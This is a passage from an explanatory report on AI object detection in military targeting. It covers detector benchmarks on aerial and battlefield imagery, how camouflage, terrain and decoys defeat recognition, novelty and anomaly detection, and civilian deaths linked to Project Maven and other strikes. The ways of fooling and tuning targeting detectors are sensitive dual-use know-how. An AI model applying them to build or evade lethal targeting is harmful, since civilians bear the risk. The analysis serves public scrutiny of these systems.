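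The comparison covered six versions of YOLO and two detectors from the DETR family. Only YOLO-World takes its categories as text. The researchers tested every model as supplied and again after further training on VisDrone, a collection of civilian drone footage from China. The table shows average precision for the best version of four of these models.

| Model | Air, as supplied | Air, after VisDrone | Ground, as supplied | Ground, after VisDrone |
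|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11 | 13.3 | 18.8 | 26.7 | 10.6 |
| YOLO-World | 15.8 | 19.2 | 28.3 | 14.6 |
| D-FINE | 16.9 | 23.4 | 26.2 | 19.9 |
| RT-DETR (largest) | 18.7 | 25.8 | 29.7 | 21.9 |

YOLO-World takes its categories as text, but this gave it no clear advantage over RT-DETR, which has a fixed list of categories. Training on civilian drone footage improved the aerial results but worsened the ground-level ones. For small objects seen from the air, no model reached 10% on a stricter version of the measure. Liezenga and colleagues conclude that developers still need military training images.

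The researchers merged civilian and military vehicles into one category, so these figures measure how well the models found vehicles, not how well they told one kind from another. For models trained on COCO, "bicycle", "boat" and "airplane" were all converted to "vehicle", so a well-placed box around a tank counted as correct even if the model had labelled it "boat". The test therefore cannot show whether typing "battle tank" would find battle tanks without also detecting buses.

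*Do Open-Vocabulary Detectors Transfer to Aerial Imagery?* (Tsourveloudis, 2026) tested detectors that had been trained mainly on photographs taken from the ground. It used 3,592 aerial and satellite images with 86,558 objects in 80 categories, and kept the categories separate. The table gives each detector's size, speed and F1 score. Grounding DINO's score is for a query with all 80 category names.

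| Model | Parameters (millions) | Images per second | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OWLv2 | 428 | 8.5 | 27.6% |
| LLMDet | 435 | 3.4 | 12.5% |
| YOLOE | 26 | 65.3 | 3.9% |
| YOLO-World | 60 | 52.1 | 2.8% |
| Grounding DINO | 218 | 3.2 | 0.5% |

OWLv2, the best of the five, found only a quarter of the objects, and 69% of its detections were false. Results also depended heavily on the source of the images. LLMDet scored 53% on one collection with fairly large, well-separated objects, while Tsourveloudis reports a score of 12% on a crowded collection with many similar types of ship and vehicle.

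Grounding DINO found 218 of the 86,558 objects with all 80 names in its query. When the query contained only the names of objects that were actually in the image, about three on average, it found 2,650. Running the detector separately for each of those names raised the number to 3,409. This is a best case, because an operator would not know in advance which names to keep. The detector still missed 96% of the objects. Adding "Aerial view of" before each name raised the share of correct detections from 60% to 93%, but the detector found fewer objects. Adding synonyms also lowered its score.

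The effect of list length seems to contradict *The Cost of Omission*, where the same family of detectors did better with 80 names than with eight. The difference may be due to the names themselves, since COCO's categories are mostly distinct, while the aerial list includes "vehicle", "passenger car" and "small car" as separate categories. Zhang and colleagues found that a closely related name can lower the score of a real member of a queried category, which is why NoM filters such names out. A sensible query set for drone video would therefore probably include the civilian objects likely to be in the scene, such as tractors and harvesters, but not several names for the same thing.

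### Speed and hardware on a drone

The fastest models in Tsourveloudis's test were among the least accurate. YOLOE processed about 20 times as many images per second as Grounding DINO but found only 2% of the objects. OWLv2 was far more accurate but processed 8.5 images per second, which is fewer than one in three frames of a 30-frame-per-second video.

A drone flying at 20 metres per second covers about 2.4 metres between the frames that OWLv2 can process. That gap may be adequate for finding parked vehicles, but it is a more serious limitation when the software is steering a weapon in the last seconds of flight.

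Better models can be fast on large processors. SAM 3 processes an image with more than 100 detected objects in 30 milliseconds on an H200, a data-centre processor unsuitable for a small drone. Memory is another constraint. At two bytes per parameter, YOLOE's 26 million parameters take up about 52 megabytes, while the 7 billion of a small general vision-language model take up about 14 gigabytes. A ground station can run the larger models on video from the drone, as long as the link works.

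YOLO-World reduces the work by converting the category names into numbers beforehand and building them into the detector, so the drone does not need to carry the text network. But an operator who wants to add "ambulance" during the flight has to send the converted name over the radio link. If jamming cuts the link, the drone keeps the categories it already had, which are then as fixed as those of an ordinary detector.

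### Describing a scene without a list

General vision-language models can describe a frame in free text. For example, a model might output "two harvesters are working in a field near a damaged tank" even though nobody had put "harvester" on a list. A person can read the description directly, or software can extract its nouns and use them as queries for an open-vocabulary detector. Nobody has to think of every category in advance, but an object that the description leaves out can still be missed or misnamed.

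Vision-language models can also describe things that are not there. *MissingBench-Verified*, a benchmark published in July 2026, found that they often report an essential part as visible when it has been removed. A model might similarly describe a gun on a vehicle that has lost its gun, because such vehicles normally have one.

Checking descriptions against a fixed vocabulary can increase false mentions of objects outside it. *CLOSE* (2026) tested a method that questions a model about each object as the model writes its name. On 500 images, checking only the words in a benchmark's official vocabulary removed all the false mentions of those words that the judges found. But the model replaced some of them with words outside the vocabulary, and false mentions of such words rose from 153 to 210. Checking against a much larger vocabulary reduced the total number of false mentions from 312 to 9,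 but removed 24% of the real objects from the descriptions.

A prompt can also reintroduce a closed list. Free text is hard to count or plot on a map, so developers often ask for answers in a fixed form. The prompt in *MissingBench-Verified* offers three numbered answers (the part is clearly visible, visible but hard to see, or not visible) but no option for a model that cannot tell.

Zhang and colleagues set a stricter limit on Qwen2.5-VL, a general vision-language model, by requiring it to return a list of boxes, each labelled with one of only eight category names. The model therefore could not label a harvester correctly even if it recognised one. Showing it all 80 COCO names while still allowing only those eight as answers lowered its F1 score from 37.5% to 28.3%. The extra names helped slightly while the model processed the image but did more harm when it wrote the answer.

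In *OSDA*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) combine free description with a standard list of categories for satellite mapping. Their software outlines regions without using category names, and a vision-language model then names and describes each one. However, they prompt the model to choose first from the main categories of China's land-use classification, and then to pick a more specific type. A region that fits none of the main categories can therefore get an accurate description under a misleading heading.

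A military report form with only the options "tank", "truck", "artillery" and "none" would also leave the model no way to report a harvester. A free-text field for other objects would let the model report it, as long as someone reads the field or the receiving software keeps it.

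## Familiar objects that look different, and new tactics

A detector can fail to report an object even when the object's name is in the label set or the query set. A tank that is covered in snow or has lost its turret in an explosion may look little like the tanks in the training images. If soldiers adopt a new tactic that uses ordinary vehicles, a detector may name every vehicle correctly but fail to report that they are being used differently.

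### How a listed object drops out of its category

A network learns whatever features help it separate the listed categories, including features of the surrounding ground. In the earlier example of a "tank" logit, a turret-like shape contributed 2.25 and the tracks contributed 2.0. Suppose the network also subtracts a constant of 3 and converts the resulting logit, z, into a score with 1/(1 + exp(−z)). An intact tank then has a logit of 1.25 and a score of 0.78. If the turret is gone, the logit falls to −1.0 and the score to 0.27, so a detector with a threshold of 0.50 discards the box.

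A detector that lists both tanks and tracked cargo carriers could also report the tank as a carrier, because it may look more like one without its turret. If the software has a rejection step, it may mark the tank as unknown, because scores such as the highest logit mainly reflect the absence of familiar features.

A new background can have a similar effect even if the object looks the same. Shaya's network could classify most MSTAR vehicles using only the ground around them. A detector that has learned to associate people with dusty ground has less evidence to detect them in a forest.

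### Maven outside the desert

Project Maven's models were much less accurate in new regions. The Economist's review of Manson's book, *Point, click, destroy* (2026), gives a success rate of 70% in Afghanistan and 30% in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. In an interview with The Wire China, Manson puts the Philippine figure at 30% or lower and adds that the objects were different too, so the drop doesn't measure the effect of the background alone.

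Neither account defines success, so the figures could be the share of listed objects that the models found or the share of boxes that were correct. Manson also says the team struggled to test accuracy, partly because it had never measured how well people did the same task. Still, if the team measured both figures in the same way, these problems are unlikely to account for a drop of 40 points.

Manson reports that the models' detection scores fell to between 10% and 30% in Ukraine, where the images included snow and Russian tanks. The scores began to recover after contractors retrained the models on images of the Russian column heading for Kyiv. The models also couldn't distinguish tanks that had lost their turrets, so the team could not use them to assess battle damage. A missing turret is only a change in appearance when the task is to count tanks, but damage assessment requires a separate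 "destroyed tank" category, which the label set may lack.

According to *Point, click, destroy*, Maven was also still producing ten incorrect detections per square kilometre long after its deployment in Ukraine. At that rate, a search of an area 20 by 20 kilometres would produce 4,000 incorrect detections.

Small disturbances can matter as much as a new climate. Manson says a single drop of sea spray can interrupt tracking on boats with only one camera.

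### A change of sensor and angle

A US Air Force experiment shows that a program's confidence may not fall when its accuracy does. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, published in 2021, reports an account of the experiment by Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior Air Force intelligence official. The experimental program first had to find one surface-to-surface missile using a sensor that viewed it at an angle, then several missiles using a second sensor that looked almost straight down. Simpson said the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time" but was confident that it was right 90% of the time.

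The 90% was the program's own confidence, not a measured accuracy. The program was right about 25 times in 100. If its average confidence was 0.9, it should have been right about 90 times. A confidence threshold of 0.50 would probably have let most of the 75 errors through.

Simpson blamed the training data, but the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so the experiment can't show which change made the classifier perform worse. Shaya's radar tests suggest that a large change of angle can do so on its own.

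### When people change their appearance on purpose

Unfamiliar terrain such as snow or jungle can make a detector fail, but an opponent can also deliberately look for whatever the detector does not recognise. Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* retells a test from Paul Scharre's 2023 book *Four Battlegrounds*. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had built a system to detect people approaching an infantry squad. Marines spent six days walking around in front of it to supply training data. On the seventh day, eight Marines tried to reach the robot carrying the sensor, and the system detected none of them. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one held a fir tree in front of him.

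The somersaulting Marines are a clear case of a listed object in an unfamiliar posture, because their bodies were in view. The cardboard box is a less clear case, because a single frame might show only a box, and "box" would then be a reasonable answer. A human guard would have been suspicious of a moving box, and could also have heard the Marines giggling inside it.

The system had learned from one squad in less than a week, so its failure is weak evidence about detectors trained on millions of varied photographs. Scharre told Task & Purpose that the result did not indicate what AI could do in 2023. His more lasting point is that military software is used against people who will keep changing their behaviour.

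Aircraft covered with tyres are a similar case. In CSIS's *AI and Advanced Technologies in the Fight*, a 2024 panel discussion, Schuyler Moore said that many computer-vision models have difficulty recognising a plane from above if there are tyres on its wings. Moore was then chief technology officer of US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East. She called it a "classic unclassified example" and gave no accuracy figures.

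Moore did not mention Russia in that remark. The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* (2024) links the remark to 2023 satellite images of Russian bombers with tyres on top at Engels air base, and treats it as confirmation of why the tyres were there. That is plausible but goes further than Moore's words. Some observers thought the tyres might give physical protection against drones. The image-matching missiles also compare sensor images with a stored library, and may not use the kind of model Moore had in mind. Her remark is good evidence that an altered outline can defeat recognition, but nobody has published figures on whether Russia's tyres did so.

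The War Zone also shows outlines of bombers painted on the ground at the same base. These would exploit the opposite error, in which the classifier gives an unlisted object a listed name. A detector that looks only at shape in a single image has little basis for telling a painted aircraft from a real one. But over several days, a real aircraft moves and crews service it. General David Allvin, then the US Air Force's chief of staff, said that decoys now have to imitate this "pattern of life" because algorithms have become so advanced.

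### A test with camouflaged vehicles

Camouflage is the most common deliberate change of appearance. Matviyuk, a Ukrainian weapon maker quoted by Air Force Times, considers autonomous targeting effective in large offensives "where targets are not camouflaged".

In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (September 2026), Stein, Eker and colleagues measured the effect of camouflage. They took a version of Grounding DINO already trained on several large general image collections and trained it further on 360 photographs of vehicles without camouflage, 24 for each of 15 military types. They then tested it on 303 photographs of camouflaged vehicles from seven of those types, including the Leopard 2 and T-90 tanks and the M109 self-propelled howitzer. Mean average precision was 86.6 on 190 photographs of the same seven types without camouflage and 56.8 on the camouflaged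 ones.

Most of the photographs were close-ups taken from the ground, and the vehicles generally remained clearly visible, so the detector's main difficulty was naming them. Six of the seven types have a barrel, a turret, a hull and tracks, so a camouflage net can hide the details that distinguish them. Many of the naming errors would disappear if all six shared a label such as "heavily armoured". In distant drone footage, camouflage could also prevent the detector from finding the vehicle.

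Photographs of camouflaged vehicles are scarce, so Stein and colleagues made artificial ones. They gave the original training photographs to two image-editing models, Qwen and Flux, with written instructions to add camouflage. Each edited picture kept the original's vehicle label. The researchers checked the results by hand because some edits enlarged or removed a gun barrel. For comparison, they also trained a detector on photographs partly covered by black bars, which hide parts of the vehicle without looking like camouflage.

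The table shows mean average precision when a quarter of the training images were altered. Multispectral camouflage is meant to hide a vehicle from several kinds of sensor, though this test used ordinary photographs.

| Altered images in training | No camouflage | All camouflage | Foliage | Netting | Multispectral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.6 | 56.8 | 54.1 | 60.4 | 75.4 |
| Black bars | 87.5 | 62.6 | 58.6 | 68.5 | 71.2 |
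| Flux edits | 87.3 | 61.4 | 59.1 | 70.4 | 66.5 |
| Qwen edits | 87.7 | 69.9 | 74.2 | 74.8 | 70.9 |
| Qwen edits, after extra training on camouflage | 86.1 | 67.5 | 68.9 | 74.3 | 76.5 |

The Qwen edits recovered 13.1 of the 29.8 points lost to camouflage, without making the detector worse on ordinary photographs. Black bars recovered 5.8 points, so part of the benefit probably comes from training on partly hidden vehicles, regardless of what hides them.

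The edits did not help with multispectral camouflage. Stein and colleagues found that neither model could reproduce it convincingly from a description, probably because general image collections contain few pictures of it. They then trained Qwen on 14 pairs of images with and without it. The detector's score rose to 76.5, which is too close to the original 75.4 to count as an improvement, given how much results varied between runs. When half the training images were edited ones, the score rose to 79.8, but the score for all camouflage fell to 64.9.

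The comparison between types of camouflage is rough because the multispectral photographs covered only four vehicle types. Stein and colleagues also tested only one detector. Their method is still promising for changes that a developer can foresee and describe. It offers less protection against unforeseen coverings, although the result with black bars suggests that some of the benefit might carry over.

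### Footage from Ukraine

Battlefield video adds blur, distance and poor image quality. In *Beyond Benchmarks* (September 2026), Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues used 289 images of vehicles cut from three public videos from Ukraine and labelled the vehicles by function, for example as armoured personnel carriers, trucks or self-propelled artillery. A version of CLIP then chose among the category names without any extra training. It was right for 81% of the vehicles in one video, 88% in another and 45% in the third, which had low image quality.

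Accuracy across all 289 images is about 78%, but in one of the three videos the classifier was wrong more often than right. Frames from the same video resemble one another, so the study covers three sets of conditions, not 289 independent tests, and cannot show how common such failures are.

Alblas and colleagues wanted to automate the search for failures of this kind, which people now do by looking through the errors for patterns. Their software turns each test image into an embedding and subtracts the average embedding for that image's category, which should leave mainly information about the surroundings and conditions. It then groups similar images and shows ten from each group to a vision-language model, which describes what they have in common in five words. If the classifier does badly on a group, the description should suggest why.

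This worked fairly well on photographs of dogs. The classifier was right on 90% of the images overall but 71% in a group of 14 whose description mentioned low resolution and blur. On the Ukrainian footage, the groups largely matched the three videos. One group came almost entirely from the poor-quality video and had an accuracy of 44%. Its description was "silhouette, color, angle, background, lighting", which did not mention image quality.

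Alblas and colleagues suggest two reasons. Military vehicles are rarer than dogs in these general models' training data, and their surroundings vary less, so the software has trouble separating the vehicle from the scene. Combining the footage with two other military collections did not solve the problem. The software sorted 2,197 images into 22 groups, most with images from only one collection. The method also needs correct labels to calculate accuracy, so it cannot detect on its own that a classifier is failing on new footage.

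### New tactics with familiar equipment

Recognizing every object correctly would not be enough to detect new tactics. *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* (Chadwick, Chao and colleagues, 2023) describes NATO's 1999 air campaign against Serbia. Serbian forces relied heavily on anti-aircraft weapons, which made allied aircraft fly higher than planned and made targets harder to locate. They also unexpectedly controlled when their missile radars transmitted. A perfect list of Serbian launchers would not have shown how their crews used the radars.

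Suppose an army starts using motorcycles to carry soldiers into attacks. If "motorcycle" is in the label set, the detector labels each one correctly. If the set contains only tanks, trucks and artillery, it may report nothing. Neither output shows that an attack has begun. Similarly, the detector would label a civilian car carrying ammunition as "car".

A new label such as "military motorcycle" would not help much, because the motorcycle may be identical to one a farmer rides. The images stay the same, but their correct interpretation changes. Wang and colleagues' formal definition of semantic shift holds the distribution of images fixed, so it fits this case better than it fits a new vehicle.

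Moore gave the examples of an enemy that starts covering things with tarpaulins or using different types of vehicle. Such changes can be frequent. Gregory Allen, who moderated the CSIS discussion, cited a colleague's view that Russian tactics change every week.

### Lists of activities

Activity recognition assigns a label to a stretch of video instead of a single image, so it can use movement. DARPA's VIRAT programme, which dates from 2008, aimed to let analysts search drone video for activities such as digging, carrying, getting into a vehicle, forming a convoy and riding a bicycle.

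These labels form a closed list too. A system with VIRAT's labels might describe the motorcycle attack as vehicles "moving together" and "accelerating", which would also fit friends on a day trip. The labels describe visible motion, and activities with different purposes can look alike. For example, soldiers digging a trench may make the same movements for hours as workers digging a drain.

*Human Activity Recognition in an Open World* (Prijatelj, Grieggs and Huang, 2022) notes that a system with no way to handle new activities would label each one as a familiar activity. The experiments begin with the activities in Kinetics-400, a collection of video clips, and gradually add others from a larger collection. The researchers want the software to label new activities "unknown" at first, then sort them into provisional categories, such as "unknown 1" and "unknown 2", until someone names them.

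They also distinguish new activities from nuisance novelty, which is novelty that does not matter to the task, such as unfamiliar blur or noise. Drone video contains a lot of blur and noise. A system that treats every shaky recording as a new activity would be no more useful than one that never detects new activities.

### Eight kinds of novelty

DARPA's SAIL-ON programme studied a wider range of surprises. *Toward Defining a Domain Complexity Measure Across Domains* (2023) describes the programme's focus as novelty that violates a system's assumptions about the world, including other agents and their interactions. One group of researchers created new situations, and another built systems that had to detect the change, identify it and adapt to it.

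The programme sorted novelty into eight levels, which Chadwick and colleagues illustrate with a simulated mission in which an AI-controlled jet must destroy an ammunition depot while avoiding two missile launchers. The last column of the table is an inference about what an ordinary object detector would report if its label set contained launchers, aircraft and buildings.

| Level | Example of a change | Likely detector output |
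|---|---|---|
| Objects | A civilian town lies near the target | Buildings |
| Agents | A launcher's missiles fly farther | The same launcher |
| Actions | A launcher becomes mobile | The same launcher in different places |
| Relations | A launcher stands closer to a site that the jet must not hit | The same launcher in a new place |
| Interactions | A mobile launcher actively approaches the jet | The same launcher, closer each time |
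| Rules | The jet may attack only at certain times | No change |
| Goals | A launcher's task changes from defending the depot to destroying the jet | The same launcher |
| Events | An enemy fighter appears during the mission | An aircraft |

Open-set recognition addresses only some of the changes in this table. It could help if the town or the fighter belonged to an unlisted category, but most of the other changes involve a launcher that the detector already classifies correctly. Software can detect some of these by comparing the launcher's position over time. A change of goal may not be visible until the launcher fires.

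The boundaries between levels are partly a matter of choice. Chadwick and colleagues acknowledge that some changes fit more than one level, and that their simple mission offers few good examples of the last three. *A Framework for Characterizing Novel Environment Transformations in General Environments* (2023) calls the sixth level "environments" instead of "rules" and notes that the higher levels may require more sophisticated models of the world.

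In the simulation, the jet's software completed the mission as long as the missiles had their usual range. When the range increased, the launchers shot the jet down. The software did not detect the change and kept sending aircraft, which were also lost. A better camera would not have helped, because the launchers looked the same, but the losses themselves were evidence of the change. If the software had assumed a 5% loss rate, three losses in a row would have had a probability of about 1 in 8,000, which is a good reason to doubt its assumptions.

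Some departures from an assumption are too small to need a response. If the software assumes a maximum range of 50 kilometres and a missile flies 51, the difference is technically novel but probably harmless. Chadwick and colleagues suggest drawing the new range from a normal distribution, with a mean of 50 kilometres and a standard deviation of 2 for an "easy" test, and a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 3 for a "hard" one. If anything up to 51 kilometres counts as ordinary variation, about 69% of the easy cases and 0.1% of the hard ones would not count as novel.

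### Unusual movement

Anomaly detection applies the same idea to movement. The software learns normal tracks and flags those that differ, without needing a name for the object or the activity. Moore described its use in air defence, where radar picks up balloons, rubbish bags and airliners, and software has to find the one object with an unusual direction and speed. This could reveal a type of drone that is not on any list. The alarm shows only that the movement is unusual, so someone still has to establish what the object is and whether it is hostile.

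The result depends on what the developers choose as normal. Suppose software counts the motorcycles that pass a point on a road each hour. If they normally arrive independently, at an average of λ per hour, the probability of seeing at least n in one hour is

P(N ≥ n) = 1 − Σ λ^k exp(−λ) / k!

where the sum runs from k = 0 to n − 1. With an average of 4, the probability of 12 or more is about 0.0009, or 1 in 1,100. With an average of 10, it is about 0.30. The same twelve motorcycles are therefore a rare event if the developers use figures from a quiet week, and nothing special if they use figures from market days.

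Rare events also become common when software checks many places. If it checked 1,000 points on the road network every hour, it would make 24,000 checks a day and raise about 22 alarms, even if every road had its normal average of 4 vehicles an hour. Real traffic would cause more alarms because people often travel in groups. A sound model of normal movement has to include how civilians live in the area.

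Developers must also choose what to measure. Each motorcycle in the attack might stay on the road and travel at an ordinary speed, so software that examined tracks one at a time would flag none of them. Counting vehicles would catch the group but miss a single car that stops at a bridge every night. A system can combine several measures, but this produces more false alarms.

Normal traffic changes over months with the seasons and the fighting, so a model that never updates will raise more and more false alarms. A model that learns continuously from recent traffic can start to treat a new tactic as normal. After a month of motorcycle attacks, for example, it could classify twelve motorcycles as routine. Keeping confirmed attacks out of the updates would prevent this, but people would have to identify those attacks.

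Movement analysis also depends on having a track. If tracks are built from a detector's boxes, an object without a box has no track. Software can instead track anything that moves across the image, which would include unlisted vehicles unless they are parked.

Large military movements raise the same difficulty, with far fewer examples to learn from. In the interview with Bateman and Manson, Manson says a Chinese exercise around Taiwan could be cover for an invasion, and that the United States would find it very difficult to tell when one became the other. She thinks AI could help by finding predictive patterns. Software could learn from past exercises what a normal one looks like, but it would have no example of an exercise that turned into an invasion of Taiwan. If the ships followed the usual pattern until the last hours, the software would have little to flag before then.

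## Civilians and civilian activity

When soldiers and farmers ride the same kinds of motorcycles, people acting on a detector's output can mistake a farmer for a soldier. The risk to the farmer depends partly on the label set, which may have no category for civilians, may group them with soldiers, or may have only a military label that fits them.

### One farmer, three label sets

Suppose a drone films a farmer standing beside a parked van. The table shows what detectors with three of the label sets described earlier might report. These outputs are inferred from the label sets, not taken from tests.

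| Label set | Farmer | Van |
|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian tracking benchmark (three vehicle categories) | No box | "Lightly armoured or unarmoured" |
| Liezenga and colleagues' merged categories | "Person" | "Vehicle" |
| KIIT-MiTA (six military categories and "vehicle") | "Soldier" | "Vehicle" |

The tracking benchmark has no category for people, so the farmer counts as background. If someone orders a strike on the van, the detector's output will not show them that a person is standing next to it. Civilians can die this way without anyone mistaking them for a target. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) describes the death of Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student in Iraq, in February 2024. His brother says a US strike hit a parked car a few metres from him. The US military later accepted that it had killed him unintentionally. Whether software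 helped choose that target is disputed.

The labels "person" and "vehicle" are correct whether the object is civilian or military. A farmer belongs to a listed category, so a rejection method would not be expected to mark him as unknown. The detector shows that someone is there, and people have to work out whether that person is a civilian or a soldier.

The only KIIT-MiTA category for people is "soldier". A farmer is a near unknown because he has the same outline as a soldier, so the detector is likely to label him as one. Clothing and weapons may not help the detector distinguish the two in images taken from a height. If each pixel covers 10 centimetres of ground, a rifle is about nine pixels long but less than one pixel wide. The label "soldier" is also more dangerous than "person" because it looks like a finding about the farmer's status, even though the detector had no other label for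 people.

### The van at Barisha

On 26 October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the Syrian village of Barisha. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that most US surveillance was focused on the compound when Maven's software detected a vehicle that human observers had missed. The ground commander then called in an attack, which killed Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. Their friend Barakat Ahmad Barakat lost his right hand. Manson's book first made Maven's role public in 2026.

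Barakat says the three men were farm labourers who had finished work at an olive press, and that his friends were driving him home. NPR's *Pentagon files reveal flaws in U.S. claims about Syrian casualties* (2023) draws on a redacted copy of the Pentagon's confidential report. According to the report, troops saw the van at 11:26 pm as it approached a junction where US forces had just engaged combatants. The van turned towards the compound and drove 165 metres along the road. At 11:27 an aircraft fired warning shots about 15 metres in front of it, then hit it as it kept moving. NPR calculates that a driver going 15 miles per hour on the unlit road would have had two or three seconds to react. US forces fired again when the men ran from the van.

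A 14-page US military review considered evidence from NPR and Airwars, which monitors civilian harm, and concluded that the raid had harmed no civilians, according to Just Security's *Baghdadi Raid Documents Suggest New US Standards for Assessing Civilian Harm*. The military said the men were combatants who had ignored the warning shots, but NPR's *Pentagon Says 2 Men Killed In Baghdadi Raid Were Combatants* (2020) reports that it found no weapons. A pilot had reported secondary explosions, which suggested the van carried explosives, but the review could not establish what had exploded. Investigators apparently never contacted Barakat.

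In 2024 Central Command told NPR it was close to finishing a second review to determine whether the men were civilians. According to Shabibi, the military never released the results.

If Shabibi's account is right, Maven correctly detected a vehicle on the road. If the men were labourers, people drew the wrong conclusion about the van. Larry Lewis of the Center for Naval Analyses (CNA), who has advised the US government on civilian casualties, told NPR that he would call this misidentification, in which forces wrongly believe that a civilian vehicle or person is a threat. The military's stated reasons were that the van drove towards the troops and did not stop. A more detailed label such as "panel van" would not have shown who was inside, since fighters use vans too.

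The detection's effect is also uncertain. It may have drawn attention to a van that would otherwise have passed unnoticed. But according to the Pentagon's report, troops watched the van as it approached, so they might have found it a little later even without Maven.

### Strikes in Somalia before and after Maven

Shabibi also compared Airwars' records of US strikes in Somalia for the two years before and after Maven arrived there in December 2017. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026) summarises the figures. The deaths per strike in the table are calculated from those figures.

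| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Much of the rise in deaths matches the rise in strikes. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The other 19 deaths reflect a higher rate.

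Several other changes could explain both increases. President Trump designated parts of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", which removed the requirement of near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians. The administration also let lower-ranking commanders approve strikes, and the military relied more on private contractors. The Intercept (2020) dates the reported designation to March 2017, so the "before" period includes about nine months under the looser rules, and the comparison does not cleanly separate their effect from Maven's.

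December 2017 is also a poor marker for when Maven could have begun to affect strikes. Kraus recounts that special operators disconnected the first version, so they were not using it for part of the "after" period.

Estimates of civilian deaths depend on which reports are counted. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* estimates 91 to 167 civilian deaths since 2007, counting only cases that US forces have confirmed or where Airwars rates the reporting as fair. The before-and-after comparison has a minimum of 104 deaths in four years, so it probably includes less certain reports. US forces have confirmed five civilian deaths for the whole campaign.

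Maven could contribute to civilian deaths by mislabeling civilians, but also by correctly finding more fighters in places where civilians live. Even a reliable estimate of Maven's effect on those deaths would therefore not isolate the effect of its categories. To separate the two causes, investigators would need to know the software's output before each strike and what was actually there.

The US military may not have such records. After the strikes that killed al-Rawi, Schuyler Moore of Central Command said that computer vision had helped identify the targets. When Airwars asked about his death, a spokesperson first said there was no indication that the military had used AI, then that it had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the strikes Moore had described. Airwars, which has read hundreds of US assessments of civilian harm, says they have not examined the technology used to choose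 targets. Shabibi finds no evidence that Maven reduced civilian harm in Somalia. That is a fair reading of the figures, which also do not show that Maven increased it.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, a cruise missile struck Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. The strike killed at least 168 people, more than 100 of them under 12, according to UN and Iranian officials cited in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026).

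It has not been established that an object classifier helped choose or check this target. The US military used AI widely in the campaign, and *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior officials who said the Maven Smart System helped identify priority targets and choose weapons. But Maven combines many kinds of data, so its use does not show that a classifier assessed the school.

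Sources interviewed for *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) blame human analysts. They say the site was probably on a target list the United States had compiled over decades. The school building once stood inside the perimeter of a Revolutionary Guard compound, but a wall separated it from the compound by 2016, according to an Amnesty International analysis cited by Livingstone. Reviewers normally recheck such targets in the last day or two before a strike. If they notice something odd, they can ask for software that compares old and new satellite images. Albergotti's sources did not know whether anyone had asked for this at Minab.

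The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that an analyst saw changes at the site years before the strike, but that investigators found the analyst's note had gone unnoticed and that military systems did not exchange data. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that AI did not necessarily create the faulty intelligence but turned it into decisions faster, leaving less opportunity to check it. This fits the other accounts, though the Pentagon's findings would be a better basis for judging it. In October, Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported that the Pentagon would withhold those findings until after the November elections.

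A standard object detector would probably not have prevented the strike, because it could have correctly labelled the school "building" both before and after the wall went up. The useful evidence was the change between images, together with public information such as business listings that included the school. Albergotti argues that AI could have found this evidence. That is plausible, but it would require image comparison and document search rather than an object detector with a fixed list of labels.

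### Target profiles

People decided to attack at Barisha and Minab, but some weapons can strike without a further human decision once their sensors detect a suitable object. Article 36, a British organisation that works to reduce harm from weapons, calls the pattern of sensor data that triggers such a weapon a "target profile". Soldiers may lay an anti-vehicle mine to stop tanks, for example, but if its target profile is a certain weight, a bus or a loaded tractor may also set it off.

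For a weapon that strikes anything its detector calls a tank, the profile is

T = {x : s_tank(x) ≥ θ}

The "tank" profile is the set of all images x whose "tank" score reaches the threshold θ. In the drone frame from the first section, a threshold of 0.50 puts both the real tank and the harvester seen from the side inside the profile. Although the category name describes what the developers intended to hit, the profile also includes everything else that scores high enough.

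The same profile can be much more dangerous to civilians in one place than another. Suppose it matches 90% of tanks and 2% of civilian vehicles. In an area with 10 tanks and 50 civilian vehicles, it would match nine tanks and one civilian vehicle. In an area with 10 tanks and 2,000 civilian vehicles, it would match nine tanks and 40 civilian vehicles. A test that measures only how well the detector finds tanks would give the same result in both areas.

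The concept does not strictly apply to Maven, because Maven passes its detections to people. Bot Mutiny, relaying The Intercept, reports that the autonomous weapons treaty under discussion at the United Nations in November 2026 would not cover such systems either, because the UN definition requires a single system to both select and strike a target. But human review can make little practical difference. One officer in Manson's book, quoted by Kraus, describes agreeing with the algorithm's conclusions in rapid succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." If a reviewer accepts nearly every detection, the detector's profile largely determines what the reviewer approves.

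The time available for review also matters. Airwars quoted the then head of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency as saying that Maven could make 1,000 targeting decisions in an hour. If 20 people divided the checking, each would have 72 seconds per decision. That may be enough time to confirm that a box contains a vehicle, but not to find out who is in the vehicle.

### Legal doubt and forced choices

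Under Article 50 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, a person counts as a civilian if there is doubt about their status. Under Article 52, an attacker who doubts whether a normally civilian object, such as a house or school, is helping the enemy's military action must presume that it is not.

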